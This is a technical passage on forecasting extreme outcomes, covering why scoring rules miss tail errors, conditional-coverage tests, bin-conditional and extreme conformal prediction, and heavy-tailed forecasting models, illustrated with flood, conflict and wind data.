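A forecast can score well even when its tail is wrong. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that, for any proper score, a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can have an expected score as close as one likes to that of the true distribution. The result requires only that some distribution with a heavier tail is available to mix in.

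Write S(F, G) for the expected score of forecast F when the truth is G. Let H have a heavier tail than G, and mix a small share λ of H into G to get the forecast M = λH + (1 − λ)G. M has a heavier tail than G however small λ is. The proof uses three facts:

1. If M were the truth, forecasting M would be at least as good as forecasting G, so S(M, M) ≤ S(G, M).
2. The expected score when M is the truth is λ times the score under H plus (1 − λ) times the score under G.
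3. If H were the truth, no forecast could beat H, so S(M, H) ≥ S(H, H).

Together they give

S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ (λ/(1 − λ)) × (S(G, H) − S(H, H)).

The last bracket doesn't depend on λ, so the difference in score shrinks to zero as λ does.

Suppose outcomes exceed y with probability e^(−y), and a forecast gives 99.9% weight to this correct distribution and 0.1% to one that exceeds y with probability 1/(1 + y)². The forecast probability of an outcome above 20 is then about 1,100 times too high, but the expected continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is worse by only about one part in 20 million.

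Weighted scores have the same limitation because they are also proper scores, and using several scores at once doesn't solve it. Allen and colleagues prove that if a collection of scores always kept a minimum distance between the truth and every forecast with a heavier tail, the largest difference in the collection would be infinite whenever the truth had a heavier tail than the forecast. Such a collection could only show whether a tail was right or wrong, and couldn't be used to rank two imperfect forecasts.

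The theorem is about the extreme end of the tail, but Brehmer and Strokorb note that users usually care about something less extreme, such as a high percentile, which scores can assess. Tail calibration plots also need data where the tails differ. In the example above, the occurrence ratio at y = 10 is 0.85, but outcomes that high occur only about 45 times in a million, so detecting the difference reliably would take about six million cases. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns that evaluating rare events can require large samples even with a suitable score.

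#### Similar scores and different tails

Wessel and colleagues found the same weakness at a moderate threshold. They forecast wind speed three days ahead at 124 British weather stations and counted winds above 12.5 m/s, about the top 2.5%, as extreme. They trained the same neural network 100 times with different random starts. All 100 had similar CRPS and good overall calibration, but in the tail some were reasonably well calibrated and others were severely miscalibrated.

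The table shows how adding the threshold-weighted CRPS to the training objective of three kinds of model changed their results on later data. The results for each of the two neural models are averages over 100 versions. Tail miscalibration is the average distance from the diagonal in a plot that combines frequency and severity.

| Model | Tail miscalibration | Threshold-weighted CRPS | Ordinary CRPS |
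|---|---|---|---|
| Linear statistical model | 45% lower | 0.12% better | 0.09% worse |
| Neural network | 49% lower | 0.28% better | 0.11% worse |
| Generative neural network | 49% lower | 0.43% better | 0.15% worse |

Tail miscalibration fell by almost half, but the weighted score improved by less than 0.5 per cent. An analyst comparing only the scores would barely have noticed the improvement in the tail.

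A forecast can even get the best score while failing both kinds of calibration. In a simulation, Wessel and colleagues combined a forecast that was calibrated overall with one that was calibrated only in the tail. The mixture with the best logarithmic score had a 72% weight on the first forecast and was calibrated neither overall nor in the tail. It scored 1.52, compared with 1.53 and 1.58 for the two originals (lower is better).

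### Predicting misses from the inputs

Other tests look for inputs where the intervals contain the outcome less often than they should. These tests need only the intervals, the inputs and the outcomes, so they suit conformal methods that don't give a full distribution.

Worst-slab coverage is the lowest coverage found in any slab of the test data. A slab is the set of cases for which some weighted sum of the inputs lies between two limits. The analyst tries many weights and limits, keeping only slabs that contain at least, say, 10% of the cases. As with the worst-covered units, picking the lowest value makes the result too low even for perfect intervals, and the bias grows with the number of inputs. Choosing the slab on half of the test data and measuring its coverage on the other half would remove the bias.

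Braun and colleagues replace the search with a classifier trained to predict, from the inputs, whether each interval contains its outcome. If coverage is 90% at every input, no classifier can do better on average than always predicting 90%. The excess risk of the target coverage (ERT) is how much better the classifier does than that constant prediction on data it was not trained on.

The recommended version, L₁-ERT, works like a bet. When the classifier predicts coverage below 90%, it gains 0.9 for each miss and loses 0.1 for each hit. When it predicts coverage above 90%, these are reversed. If coverage is exactly 90%, either bet breaks even on average. If half the inputs have 80% coverage and the other half 100%, a perfect classifier gains an average of 0.1 per case, which is the average distance of coverage from 90%. A weaker classifier gains less, so apart from chance the result is a lower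 bound on the true distance.

They tested the measures on simulated data with eight inputs, of which only one affected the spread of the outcome. One set of 90% intervals had constant width, and the other was exactly right at every input. With 1,500 test cases, the results were:

| Measure | Value if coverage is 90% everywhere | Constant-width intervals | Correct intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-slab coverage | 90% | 74.0% | 79.0% |
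| Average gap across clusters of inputs | 0 | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| L₁-ERT | 0 | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |

For the constant-width intervals, the true average distance from 90% coverage was 9.8 points, close to the L₁-ERT estimate. Worst-slab coverage made the correct intervals look seriously faulty, and the results for the clusters barely differed between the two sets of intervals. A measure that grouped cases by outcome also made the correct intervals look faulty, because it put extreme outcomes together.

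Zhou, Zhang and colleagues take a similar approach in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*. They train a classifier to estimate coverage at each input and adjust its probabilities to match observed frequencies. Their Conditional Validity Index is the average distance between the estimates and the nominal level, with separate totals for coverage that is too low and too high. They also plot the estimates from lowest to highest, so a steep drop at the left end indicates a small group of inputs with very poor coverage.

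The index averages the classifier's own estimates, so random errors in those estimates can make the coverage of correct intervals look uneven. ERT is less vulnerable to this because it scores the classifier only on new data.

Zhou and colleagues compared the ranking by their index with the true ranking in simulations with nine interval methods. The weighted rank correlation was 0.90 in both settings with normal noise and about 0.79 in the two with very heavy-tailed noise. Even with heavy tails, the method ranked first by the index was usually among the best.

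#### What these tests can show about extremes

A good classifier can find high-risk inputs whose intervals are too narrow, as they are for the strongest steels. When the extremes come from noise that no input predicts, the forecast passes the tests, as it should, even if its tail coverage rate is low.

Tests that use a classifier are stricter than tail calibration in one respect. A forecaster who ignores the season can pass the test for tail calibration by issuing a correct long-run distribution, but a classifier given the season as an input will detect if the intervals miss more outcomes in the wet months.

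But total coverage can hide errors at the upper end. The unfocused forecaster has 90% coverage at every input and passes, although all the misses for half of its intervals are above the upper end. To check for this, an analyst could train the classifier to predict whether an outcome will be above the upper end and compare its performance with a constant prediction of 5%.

Small high-risk groups are also easy to overlook. If 2% of inputs have 50% coverage and the rest have about 90%, the group adds only 0.8 points to the average distance from the 90% target. In the simulation by Braun and colleagues, L₁-ERT for correct intervals had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, so a fault of that size would be indistinguishable from noise. Checking coverage separately among cases with a high predicted upper end would make the fault easier to see.

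## Calibrating intervals separately by size of outcome

Calibrating intervals separately for ordinary and extreme outcomes lets a forecaster guarantee 90% tail coverage without knowing the true distribution of the outcome. The many small errors among ordinary cases then no longer determine the interval width for extreme ones.

### Mondrian conformal prediction

The general technique is Mondrian conformal prediction, whose name refers to Piet Mondrian's paintings of rectangles. It divides all possible cases into groups and computes a separate error quantile for each. A function g assigns every combination of input x and outcome y to one of the groups. Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2023), in *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression*, call g a taxonomy function and let it depend on the inputs, the outcome or both. For every group k with positive probability, the guarantee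 is

P(Y ∈ C(X) | g(X, Y) = k) ≥ 1 − α.

If the outcome is a category and each category is calibrated separately, the technique is called label-conditional conformal prediction. Ding and colleagues, for example, calibrated each plant species separately. If the outcome is a number divided into ranges, calibrating each range separately guarantees a tail coverage rate of at least 1 − α for the top range.

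Groups that depend only on the inputs are simple to use, because the forecaster knows the group in advance and looks up one quantile. When the groups depend on the outcome, the forecaster doesn't yet know which quantile applies. The method therefore goes through every possible outcome y and does the following:

1. Find the group that the case would belong to if the outcome were y.
2. Compute the error that the forecast would have, such as the distance between y and the prediction.
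3. Compare this error with the quantile for that group, which is the error of rank ⌈(nₖ + 1)(1 − α)⌉ among its nₖ calibration cases.
4. Keep y if the error is no larger than the quantile.

The prediction set consists of all the values that remain.

### Why the guarantee holds

Suppose the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, and the new case turns out to belong to group k. Swapping two members of the group doesn't change which places in the list of cases belong to group k. Given those places, every order of the members is equally likely, so the members are exchangeable among themselves. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this for any group that the analyst defines in advance.

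The rank argument for split conformal prediction then applies within the group, so coverage there is at least 1 − α and, if there are no ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(nₖ + 1). Average coverage is therefore at least 1 − α.

The proof works even though nobody knows the outcome's group beforehand, because whether the set contains the outcome depends on only one comparison. If the outcome turns out to be 130, the set covers it exactly when 130 passed its comparison with the errors of the group that 130 belongs to. The comparisons for all other values affect only the size of the set.

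Grouping cases by prediction instead would be simpler, but it would guarantee 90% coverage among cases with high predictions rather than high outcomes. The intervals could still miss more than 10% of the high outcomes that followed low predictions.

### The bin-conditional algorithm

Randahl and colleagues adapted label-conditional calibration to numerical outcomes in their paper on armed conflict, and called the result bin-conditional conformal prediction. The algorithm has eight steps:

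1. Split the data into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Train a model on the training set.
3. Compute the model's error for each calibration case.
4. Sort these errors into bins according to the observed outcomes.
5. Choose the nominal level, 1 − α.
6. For each new case, run split conformal prediction once for every bin, considering only possible outcomes inside that bin.
7. In each bin, keep the outcomes whose error is within the bin's quantile.
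8. Combine the pieces from all the bins.

With absolute errors, steps 6 and 7 need no search, because each bin's piece is the part of the interval "prediction plus or minus the bin's quantile" that lies inside the bin.

Suppose a model forecasts monthly deaths in a conflict, with one bin for months with fewer than 100 deaths and another for the rest. On the calibration set, the 90% error quantile is 20 in the lower bin and 80 in the upper one. For a prediction of 70, the lower bin's quantile gives an interval of 50 to 90, which lies entirely within that bin. The upper bin's quantile gives an interval that extends up to 150, but only the values from 100 to 150 fall within that bin. The prediction set is therefore [50, 90] together with [100, 150].

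The same two quantiles give differently shaped sets for other predictions:

| Prediction | Piece below 100 | Piece from 100 up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 to 30 | None |
| 70 | 50 to 90 | 100 to 150 |
| 90 | 70 to 99 | 100 to 170 |
| 150 | None | 100 to 230 |

For a prediction of 150, the set's lower limit is 100, although the upper bin's quantile alone would put it at 70. An outcome of 95 would fall in the lower bin, where an error of 55 is far too large to be included.

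### Separate pieces or one interval

The set for a prediction of 70 has a gap between 90 and 100 because the method checks how unusual that prediction would be for each possible death toll. If 95 people died, the error would be 25, which is unusual in quieter months. If 140 people died, the error would be 70, which would be ordinary. The gap therefore doesn't mean that 95 deaths are less likely than 140. A relief agency planning for next month needs to know how likely each toll is when the prediction is 70, which the method doesn't check.

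To avoid gaps, the analyst can join the pieces into one interval, from the lowest end to the highest. In this example, the joined interval is [50, 150], which also covers 91 to 99, the outcomes the lower bin had excluded. Joining can only add outcomes, so coverage in every bin still reaches the nominal level but may exceed it. In a simulation with four bins, Randahl and colleagues found that joining raised coverage in the third quarter of outcomes from 90% to 95%.

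They consider separate pieces more principled because coverage stays close to the nominal level, but acknowledge that decision-makers may find them less intuitive. The choice makes no difference to someone who needs only an upper limit, such as the number of deaths to prepare for, because the highest value is the same either way.

### Choosing the bins

The bins can have any cut points, so they needn't be equal in width or in number of cases. Randahl and colleagues recommend choosing bins based on which outcomes matter to the user. In their conflict data, about 87% of country-months had no deaths, so they gave zero its own bin. They divided the other country-months at cut points that grew roughly exponentially, with a top bin for 149 deaths or more. They describe this choice of bins as essentially arbitrary.

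More bins make coverage more even across outcomes but usually widen the sets, because each bin has to reach the nominal level by itself. With a single bin, the method is ordinary split conformal prediction. Randahl and colleagues suggest using only enough bins to get suitable coverage in the ranges that matter most, rather than as many as the data allow.

The proof assumes the cut points don't depend on the calibration data. Percentiles of the training outcomes meet this condition, but Randahl and colleagues used percentiles of the calibration outcomes in their simulation, which don't quite meet it. Toccaceli (2026), in *CRPS-Optimal Binning for Univariate Conformal Regression*, discusses a similar problem for bins along an input variable. The method in that paper uses the observed outcomes to place the bin edges, which mildly violates exchangeability, though less so as the bins grow. In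 a test with only 66 observations, its 90% intervals covered 86.9% of outcomes. Differences between the cases inside each bin may also have contributed to the shortfall.

#### How many cases a bin needs

The minimum calibration count for split conformal prediction applies to each bin separately, so each bin needs at least 9 calibration cases at the 90% level, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. If a bin has fewer, every prediction set includes the whole bin. If that bin is the top one and has no upper edge, every set extends to infinity.

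The table shows how large the whole calibration set must be for the top bin to contain this minimum number on average.

| Top bin | 90% level | 95% level | 99% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% of outcomes | 90 | 190 | 990 |
| Top 5% | 180 | 380 | 1,980 |
| Top 1% | 900 | 1,900 | 9,900 |

These numbers are too small to rely on. With 900 independent calibration cases, the chance that at least nine fall in the top 1% of the outcome distribution is only about 54%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 1,440 cases.

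A finite quantile can also be very imprecise. At the 90% level, a bin with 9 to 18 cases uses its largest error as the quantile, so one unusual case sets the width for every extreme outcome. Coverage in the bin varies from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points for nine cases and about 3 points for 99 cases.

#### Coverage at the far end of the top bin

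Coverage can be as uneven within a bin as it is across the whole population under ordinary calibration. If the top bin contains the highest 5% of outcomes and has 90% coverage, all its misses could be in the highest 0.5% of all outcomes, where coverage would be zero.

Errors usually grow with the outcome, so the misses tend to be among the largest outcomes. Randahl and colleagues found that coverage of the highest outcomes was well below 90% even with six bins. The same problem arises for a forecaster who has no information about individual cases, always predicts the average, and gives the top 10% of outcomes their own bin. The error in that bin grows with the outcome, so the 90% prediction set reaches the 99th percentile and misses every outcome above it.

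Adding another bin at the top moves the problem to larger outcomes but doesn't remove it. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% level, the smallest top bin with a finite quantile contains about the highest 0.9% of outcomes. Coverage can still be lower for the largest outcomes in that bin, and the bin can't be divided further using the same calibration data.

### The price when inputs are weak

The guarantee holds for any model, including one that has learned nothing. If the inputs carry no information about the outcome, the prediction sets can't be larger on days when an extreme is coming. To cover 90% of the outcomes in the top decile (the highest 10%), the sets must therefore contain an average of 90% of that decile's probability, whether or not an extreme is coming, so at least half of the sets must contain 80% or more of it.

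This can make the sets very large. Suppose a model always predicts 2, the median of the earlier outcome that exceeds any value y above 1 with probability 1/y. With plenty of calibration data, ordinary 90% split conformal intervals run from 1 to 10, after removing impossible values below 1, so they miss the whole top decile. Calibrating separately for outcomes below 10 and outcomes of 10 or more gives a set made up of two intervals, 1 to 5.3 and 10 to 100. Tail coverage rises from zero to 90%, but the total length is more than ten times as great. The model's predictions are no better, and every case gets the same set.

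Calibrating separately by size of outcome extends the intervals less when the inputs are better. The next table uses the normal model from the discussion of correct forecasts to compare ordinary 90% intervals with sets that have a separate bin for the top decile, assuming plenty of calibration data. Reach is how far the interval, or the upper piece of the set, can extend above the prediction, measured in standard deviations of the outcome.

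| Variance explained | Top-decile coverage, ordinary | Reach, ordinary | Reach, binned | Share entering the top decile, ordinary | Share entering the top decile, binned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.64 | 2.33 | 100% | 100% |
| One third | 64% | 1.34 | 1.87 | 54% | 85% |
| Nine tenths | 86% | 0.52 | 0.58 | 21% | 23% |

When the inputs explain a third of the variance, 85% of the binned sets include values in the top 10% of outcomes. A town that prepared for a flood whenever its set included one would be preparing most of the time. When the inputs explain nine tenths of the variance, the sets need to grow only a little to reach 90% tail coverage, but their coverage was already close to 90% before binning.

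Angelopoulos and colleagues argue more generally that requiring high coverage at rare outcomes conflicts with the purpose of a prediction interval, which is to list the plausible values.

Binned calibration brings tail coverage to about 90% for good and bad models alike, so tail coverage can't show which model is better. To compare models, an analyst should look at how wide the prediction sets are and how often they extend into the top bin when the outcome isn't extreme.

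### Why users may accept the price

Randahl and colleagues argue that the upper range often matters most to forecast users. The best single prediction for a stable country may be zero deaths next month, even if the chance of more than 1,000 is alarming. An agency may accept wide prediction sets if it would suffer far more from failing to anticipate such a month than from preparing unnecessarily, even though correct forecasts need not cover 90% of extremes.

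Binned calibration also adds less width than giving every case a 99.5% interval, the level needed to guarantee 90% coverage in the top 5% of outcomes through average coverage alone. Separate bins widen the set only where it includes high outcomes. In the conflict deaths example, a prediction of 10 still gives a set from 0 to 30, whereas applying the upper bin's quantile of 80 everywhere would extend it to 90.

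The user can choose which range of outcomes the guarantee applies to. The method needs only point predictions and past outcomes, not a full forecast distribution or a model of the tail.

### When extremes become more common

Binned calibration has another advantage if the frequency of extremes changes after calibration. Let πₖ be the share of future cases in bin k and cₖ the coverage in that bin. Average coverage is then

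π₁c₁ + π₂c₂ + … + π_K c_K,

where K is the number of bins. The coverage cₖ depends on the cases inside bin k and on the calibration errors from that bin, but not on how many future cases fall there. If every cₖ is at least 90%, average coverage is at least 90% for any set of shares.

Ordinary calibration doesn't have this protection. In the earlier example, the intervals covered 36% of the highest tenth of river levels and 96% of the rest, or 90% on average. If levels that high made up 30% of cases instead of 10%, and coverage within each group stayed the same, average coverage would fall to 0.7 × 96% + 0.3 × 36% = 78%. Intervals with 90% coverage in both groups would still cover 90% overall.

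*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes the corresponding assumption for categories, called label shift, in which the proportions of the categories change but the distribution of inputs within each category stays the same. The paper's example is a disease that becomes more common in a pandemic while its symptoms remain the same.

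*Powerful batch conformal prediction for classification* (2024) compared methods that pool all the calibration data with methods that calibrate each class separately, using photographs of animals. Of the 2,000 calibration images, 10% showed birds, 30% cats and 60% dogs, but each test batch had two birds, three cats and no dogs. Over 1,000 repetitions, the pooled methods could fall far below their nominal coverage, whereas the class-by-class methods maintained it.

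An alternative is to correct the pooled calibration for the categories' new shares. Podkopaev and Ramdas weight each calibration case by its category's new share divided by its old share, then use a weighted quantile of the errors. If a category has grown from 10% to 30% of cases, each of its calibration cases gets a weight of 3. The new shares are usually unknown, so Podkopaev and Ramdas estimate them from new inputs without outcomes. On wine quality data, coverage was slightly lower with the estimated weights than with the true ones, but much better than with no correction.

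Because weighting restores only average coverage, it can give smaller sets but doesn't guarantee coverage of the extremes. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) points out that coverage within each class is a stronger guarantee and leads to larger sets than a method designed for one particular shift. But separate calibration doesn't require the forecaster to estimate the new proportions.

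#### Changes inside a bin

For a numerical outcome, separate calibration protects coverage when the share of outcomes in each bin changes, but only if the distribution of both inputs and outcomes inside each bin stays the same. If floods become more severe as well as more frequent, the top bin contains more of the outcomes with the largest errors, and its coverage can fall. Coverage can also fall if floods of the same height have a new cause, such as snowmelt in a basin where the model was trained only on floods caused by heavy rain.

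Conflict data may change in both ways over time. Randahl and colleagues mostly used random splits, which make the exchangeability assumption more plausible. When they split the data by date instead, the binned method's coverage was close to nominal but slightly too low in the tails.

New inputs alone can't always repair such a failure. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that, if the relationship between inputs and categories can change in any way, no method can recover the correct quantile for every category without new cases whose categories are known. Bins of a numerical outcome have the same problem. A forecaster needs at least nine new extremes to recalibrate 90% intervals for the top 1% bin. Collecting nine takes an average of 900 new cases if extremes still make up 1% of outcomes.

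## Intervals for outcomes beyond the range of the data

A bin for extreme outcomes needs at least nine past extremes to give a finite 90% interval, but the events that people fear most may be rarer than anything in the calibration set. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) point out in *Extreme Conformal Prediction* that flood protection and the reserves of banks and insurers call for confidence levels close to 100%, which the law sometimes requires. A town might want a limit that the river's level exceeds on only one day in 10,000, which is the upper end of a one-sided 99.99% interval.

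Intervals at such a high level would also contain most extremes. Average coverage of 99.99% guarantees a tail coverage rate of at least 90% for the largest 0.1% of outcomes, by the lower bound given earlier, 1 − α/p. But it is hard to reach 99.99% with a finite interval when there are only a few thousand past cases.

### Why split conformal intervals become infinite

With 3,000 calibration cases and a 99.99% level, the rank formula for split conformal prediction calls for the 3,001st smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the interval is infinite. This happens whenever the allowed miss rate α is below 1/(n + 1), because a new error exceeds all n calibration errors with probability 1/(n + 1), so an interval based on even the largest of them would miss too often. A finite 99.99% interval needs at least 9,999 calibration cases, or more than 27 years of daily data.

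Finite intervals close to this limit are unreliable. With 999 cases, a 99.9% interval depends entirely on the largest error. Its miss rate averages 0.1% across calibration sets but exceeds 0.3% in one set in 20.

Another distribution-free method wouldn't help. Suppose a method always gives finite intervals and learns from 3,000 past cases, and suppose a random 0.03% of the outcomes in any population are moved to some enormous value. A sample of 3,000 has a 41% chance of containing none of the moved outcomes. The method then gives the same interval it would have given for the original population, and if the enormous value is large enough, that interval almost certainly stops short of it. The method therefore misses about 0.03% × 41% = 0.012% of outcomes, more than the 0.01% that a 99.99% interval allows.

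According to *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026), there is no information in regions without data, so any guarantee in those regions needs additional assumptions.

### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory provides such assumptions. It studies exceedances, which are the outcomes above a high threshold u, and it shows that for most well-known distributions they approach a single family of curves as u rises. The family is the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD):

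P(Y > y | Y > u) ≈ (1 + ξ(y − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ), for y above u.

The scale σ measures how far exceedances typically go beyond the threshold. The shape parameter ξ determines how quickly very large outcomes become rare:

- If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. The probability of exceeding y falls like a power of y, and for ξ of 0.5 or more the variance is infinite.
- If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−(y − u)/σ), an exponential decline. The normal distribution approaches this case.
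- If ξ is negative, outcomes can't exceed a ceiling at u − σ/ξ.

The GPD suits extrapolation because its shape parameter ξ stays the same as the threshold rises. If exceedances over u follow a GPD with shape ξ and scale σ, then exceedances over any higher threshold v follow a GPD with shape ξ and scale σ + ξ(v − u). An analyst can therefore estimate ξ from moderately large outcomes and apply it to outcomes larger than any observed.

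To find an extreme quantile, multiply the GPD formula by the share of outcomes above u, set the result equal to the desired probability and solve for y. If a share 1 − τ₀ of outcomes exceeds u, the quantile at a higher level τ is

Q(τ) = u + (σ/ξ) × [((1 − τ₀)/(1 − τ))^ξ − 1].

Suppose an analyst has 800 daily river levels, and 40 of them, or 5%, are above 300 cm. The expected number above the 99.9% quantile is only 0.8, so counting can't locate it. If the fit to the 40 exceedances gives σ = 30 cm and ξ = 0.2, the quantile is

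300 + (30/0.2) × [(0.05/0.001)^0.2 − 1] = 300 + 150 × 1.187 = 478 cm.

The result depends heavily on ξ. The table keeps u and σ fixed and changes only the shape.

| Shape ξ | 99.9% quantile | 99.99% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 381 cm | 407 cm |
| 0 | 417 cm | 486 cm |
| 0.2 | 478 cm | 670 cm |
| 0.4 | 584 cm | 1,126 cm |

With 40 exceedances, the standard error of ξ is about 0.19, so the data barely distinguish adjacent rows. The 99.99% quantile could plausibly be below 5 m or above 11 m.

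A lower threshold would add exceedances and reduce this uncertainty, but it would also increase the bias, because the GPD is accurate only far enough into the tail.

### Extreme conformal prediction

Pasche and colleagues apply the GPD to the errors of a forecasting model instead of to the outcomes themselves. For a one-sided interval at level 1 − α, the method has five steps:

1. On the training data, fit a model that predicts the 1 − α quantile of the outcome from the inputs. At such high levels, this model also has to extrapolate.
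2. For each calibration case, compute the score, which is the outcome minus the predicted quantile.
3. Fit a GPD to the scores above a high threshold, such as their 95th percentile.
4. Use the fitted GPD to estimate an extreme quantile of the scores, and take the upper end of a confidence interval for it.
5. Add this value to the predicted quantile for each new case.

If the model's 99.99% quantile for tomorrow is 420 cm and the correction is 35 cm, the interval runs from the lowest possible level to 455 cm.

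The confidence interval in step 4 allows for error in the fitted GPD. Let q be the true 1 − α₁ quantile of the scores, and let U be the upper end of a confidence interval that contains q with probability at least 1 − α₂. A new score is at most q with probability at least 1 − α₁, and U is at least q with probability at least 1 − α₂. The new case is independent of the calibration set, so both happen with probability at least (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂), and then the new score is at most U. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α if

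(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) ≥ 1 − α.

For a 99.99% interval, α₁ and α₂ can each be 0.005%. The correction is then the upper end of a 99.995% confidence interval for the 99.995% quantile.

This argument holds exactly for any sample size, provided the confidence interval has its stated coverage. The GPD and the usual ways of computing confidence intervals are approximations that become accurate as the calibration set and the threshold grow, so the guarantee is asymptotic, unlike that of split conformal prediction. The guarantee also requires the calibration and new cases to come from the same distribution. The model in step 1 needn't be correct, although a poor one gives intervals that suit individual cases less well.

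#### Simulated data

Pasche and colleagues simulated outcomes whose spread depended on two of ten inputs. In the main setting, the noise followed Student's t-distribution, a bell curve with heavy tails, and the heaviness also varied with the inputs. They used about 1,000, 3,200 or 10,000 calibration cases and five coverage levels from 99.9% to 99.999%, and repeated each combination 100 times. Split conformal intervals were infinite in nine of the 15 combinations.

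The table compares four ways of setting the correction when the model in step 1 gives the true quantiles.

| Correction | Average coverage | Numerical problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPD estimate without a confidence interval | Too low at the highest levels with small calibration sets | None reported |
| Profile likelihood | On or above target in every setting | Up to 85% of runs with 1,000 cases; none with 10,000 |
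| Bootstrap | Slightly too low at the highest levels | None |
| Normal approximation | Slightly too low at the highest levels | Unstable with small calibration sets |

The profile likelihood method includes every quantile value that a well-fitting GPD could have. Its confidence interval can extend much further up than down, which reflects the uncertainty about a heavy tail better than a symmetric interval does. The 85% failure rate occurred at the 99.999% level, where the method had to estimate the 99.9995% quantile from 50 exceedances. Pasche and colleagues recommend using the profile likelihood, or the bootstrap when it fails.

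They repeated the experiment with a neural network trained on 5,000 cases. Before correction, the network's 99.9% to 99.999% quantiles covered too few outcomes. After the profile likelihood correction, average coverage was slightly too low in only one setting, the 99.999% level with the largest calibration set. A linear model that fitted the data badly also reached its coverage targets after correction. The main drawback was excess coverage, especially at the lower levels and when the noise was normally distributed.

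#### Floods in Bern

The same article applies the method to one-day-ahead forecasts of the flow of the river Aare in Bern. Each forecast used the previous ten days of rainfall at six upstream sites and of flow at an upstream gauge. The researchers trained five models on data from 1939 to 1951, calibrated them on the next ten years and tested them on the following 38. Because floods are more common in late spring and summer, the researchers gave more weight to calibration days from the same season as the forecast.

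| Nominal level | Days expected above the limit in 38 years | Split conformal | Extreme conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,776 | Close to target | Same as split conformal |
| 99.9% | 14 | Coverage too low | On or above target |
| 99.99% | 1.4 | Infinite | On or above target |

Extreme conformal prediction met or exceeded its target coverage for all five models. In a plot of one test year for the neural network that fitted best, the method's upper limits at 99.9% were not much higher than those of split conformal prediction, and in some seasons they were lower. At 99.99% they were finite and still followed the changes in the river's flow. On 25 July 1973, the flow exceeded the network's own 99.99% quantile but not the corrected limit.

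The evidence is weakest at the 99.99% level, which matters most. Being on target there means at most one day above the limit. If the true miss rate were twice the target and days were independent, that would still happen 24% of the time. The five models also don't provide five independent tests, because they were all tested on the same floods.

Varying the calibration period from 3 to 15 years provides a stronger check. With up to five years of calibration data, split conformal intervals were infinite at the 99.9% level, while the extreme conformal intervals were finite and reached their target coverage in almost all combinations of model, level and period. The test data contain enough days to detect a large shortfall in coverage at 99.9%.

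All of these results use data up to 1999. Pasche and colleagues left out later years because the distribution of the river's flow changed substantially, so the results don't show how the method would perform after such a change.

### Forecasting models with heavy tails

Another approach is to build a heavy tail into the forecasting model, so that its quantiles are high enough. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLévy*, trained a neural network to forecast a mixture of three Lévy stable distributions. Each has a stability index α between 0 and 2. When α is below 2, the variance is infinite and the chance of exceeding a large value y falls roughly as y^(−α). In GPD terms, ξ is then 1/α, so it is always above 0.5. Other parameters set the location, scale and skewness, and the skewness can make the upper tail heavier than the lower one.

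Most stable distributions have no formula for their density, which rules out the usual training by maximum likelihood. The researchers instead used the characteristic function, the average of e^(iτY) at each frequency τ, which determines the distribution and does have a formula. They trained the network to bring its forecast characteristic function close to e^(iτy), where y is the observed outcome. They gave high frequencies less weight because these carry mostly noise.

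The tests used hourly Bitcoin returns, daily COVID-19 cases and simulated data. Coverage here is the share of outcomes below the predicted 99.5% quantile, averaged over five training runs.

| Data | DeepLévy | Mixture of Student's t | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin returns | 97.9% | 96.8% | 92.7% |
| COVID-19 cases | 96.8% | 95.6% | 91.6% |
| Simulated | 98.1% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Average | 97.6% | 96.5% | 93.2% |

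DeepLévy's coverage was the closest to 99.5% on every data set, but 2.4% of outcomes still exceeded a limit that only 0.5% should exceed. With the mixture of Student's t-distributions, 3.5% of outcomes exceeded the limit, but its forecasts were more accurate overall, with an average CRPS of 0.266 compared with 0.293 for DeepLévy (lower is better).

Some of the remaining shortfall arises because Yang and colleagues computed the quantiles from 100 samples per forecast. Even if the forecast were correct, a new outcome would exceed the largest of 100 samples about 1% of the time, so coverage could be at most about 99%. More samples would probably help all the models.

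Several features of the test favour a heavy-tailed model. The simulated data came from Lévy stable distributions, and Yang and colleagues selected the Bitcoin and COVID-19 periods for their heavy tails. In the calmest third of the Bitcoin results, a single Student's t-distribution had slightly better coverage than DeepLévy, 97.4% compared with 97.1%. The breakdown by volatility is hard to trust, though, because DeepLévy's coverage in the three groups (97.1%, 96.4% and 95.4%) can't average to the 97.9% reported for Bitcoin as a whole.

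The measure averages over all cases, so it isn't a tail coverage rate. It also leaves out the lower tail, so it doesn't show how often Bitcoin fell further than forecast.

DeepLévy has no calibration step. Extreme conformal prediction works with any model, so an analyst could use it to correct the quantiles that DeepLévy predicts.

### Repairing the tail of a generative model

Retraining a large model to give it a heavier tail can take a lot of computation, and it requires many extreme examples. Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello (2026), in *Radial Tail Repair*, instead correct the output of a model that is already trained. They work with diffusion models, which turn random noise into realistic samples step by step, and their method also applies to the related flow-matching models. Standard versions of these models start from normally distributed noise and tend to produce too few extremes.

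A sample may consist of many numbers, such as the rainfall in 150 cities during one hour. The method treats it as a point with a radius, its distance from zero, and a direction, which describes how the total is spread over the cities. For many heavy-tailed distributions, radius and direction become independent far from zero, and the radius follows a power law. The repair has three steps:

1. Find a radius u beyond which a statistical test no longer shows dependence between radius and direction, in both the real and the generated data.
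2. Beyond u, fit a power law to each. The probability of exceeding r is π(r/u)^(−a), where π is the share of samples beyond u and a is the tail index. A smaller index means a heavier tail.
3. Move each generated sample outward along its own direction, to the radius that real data exceed as often as generated data exceeded the old one.

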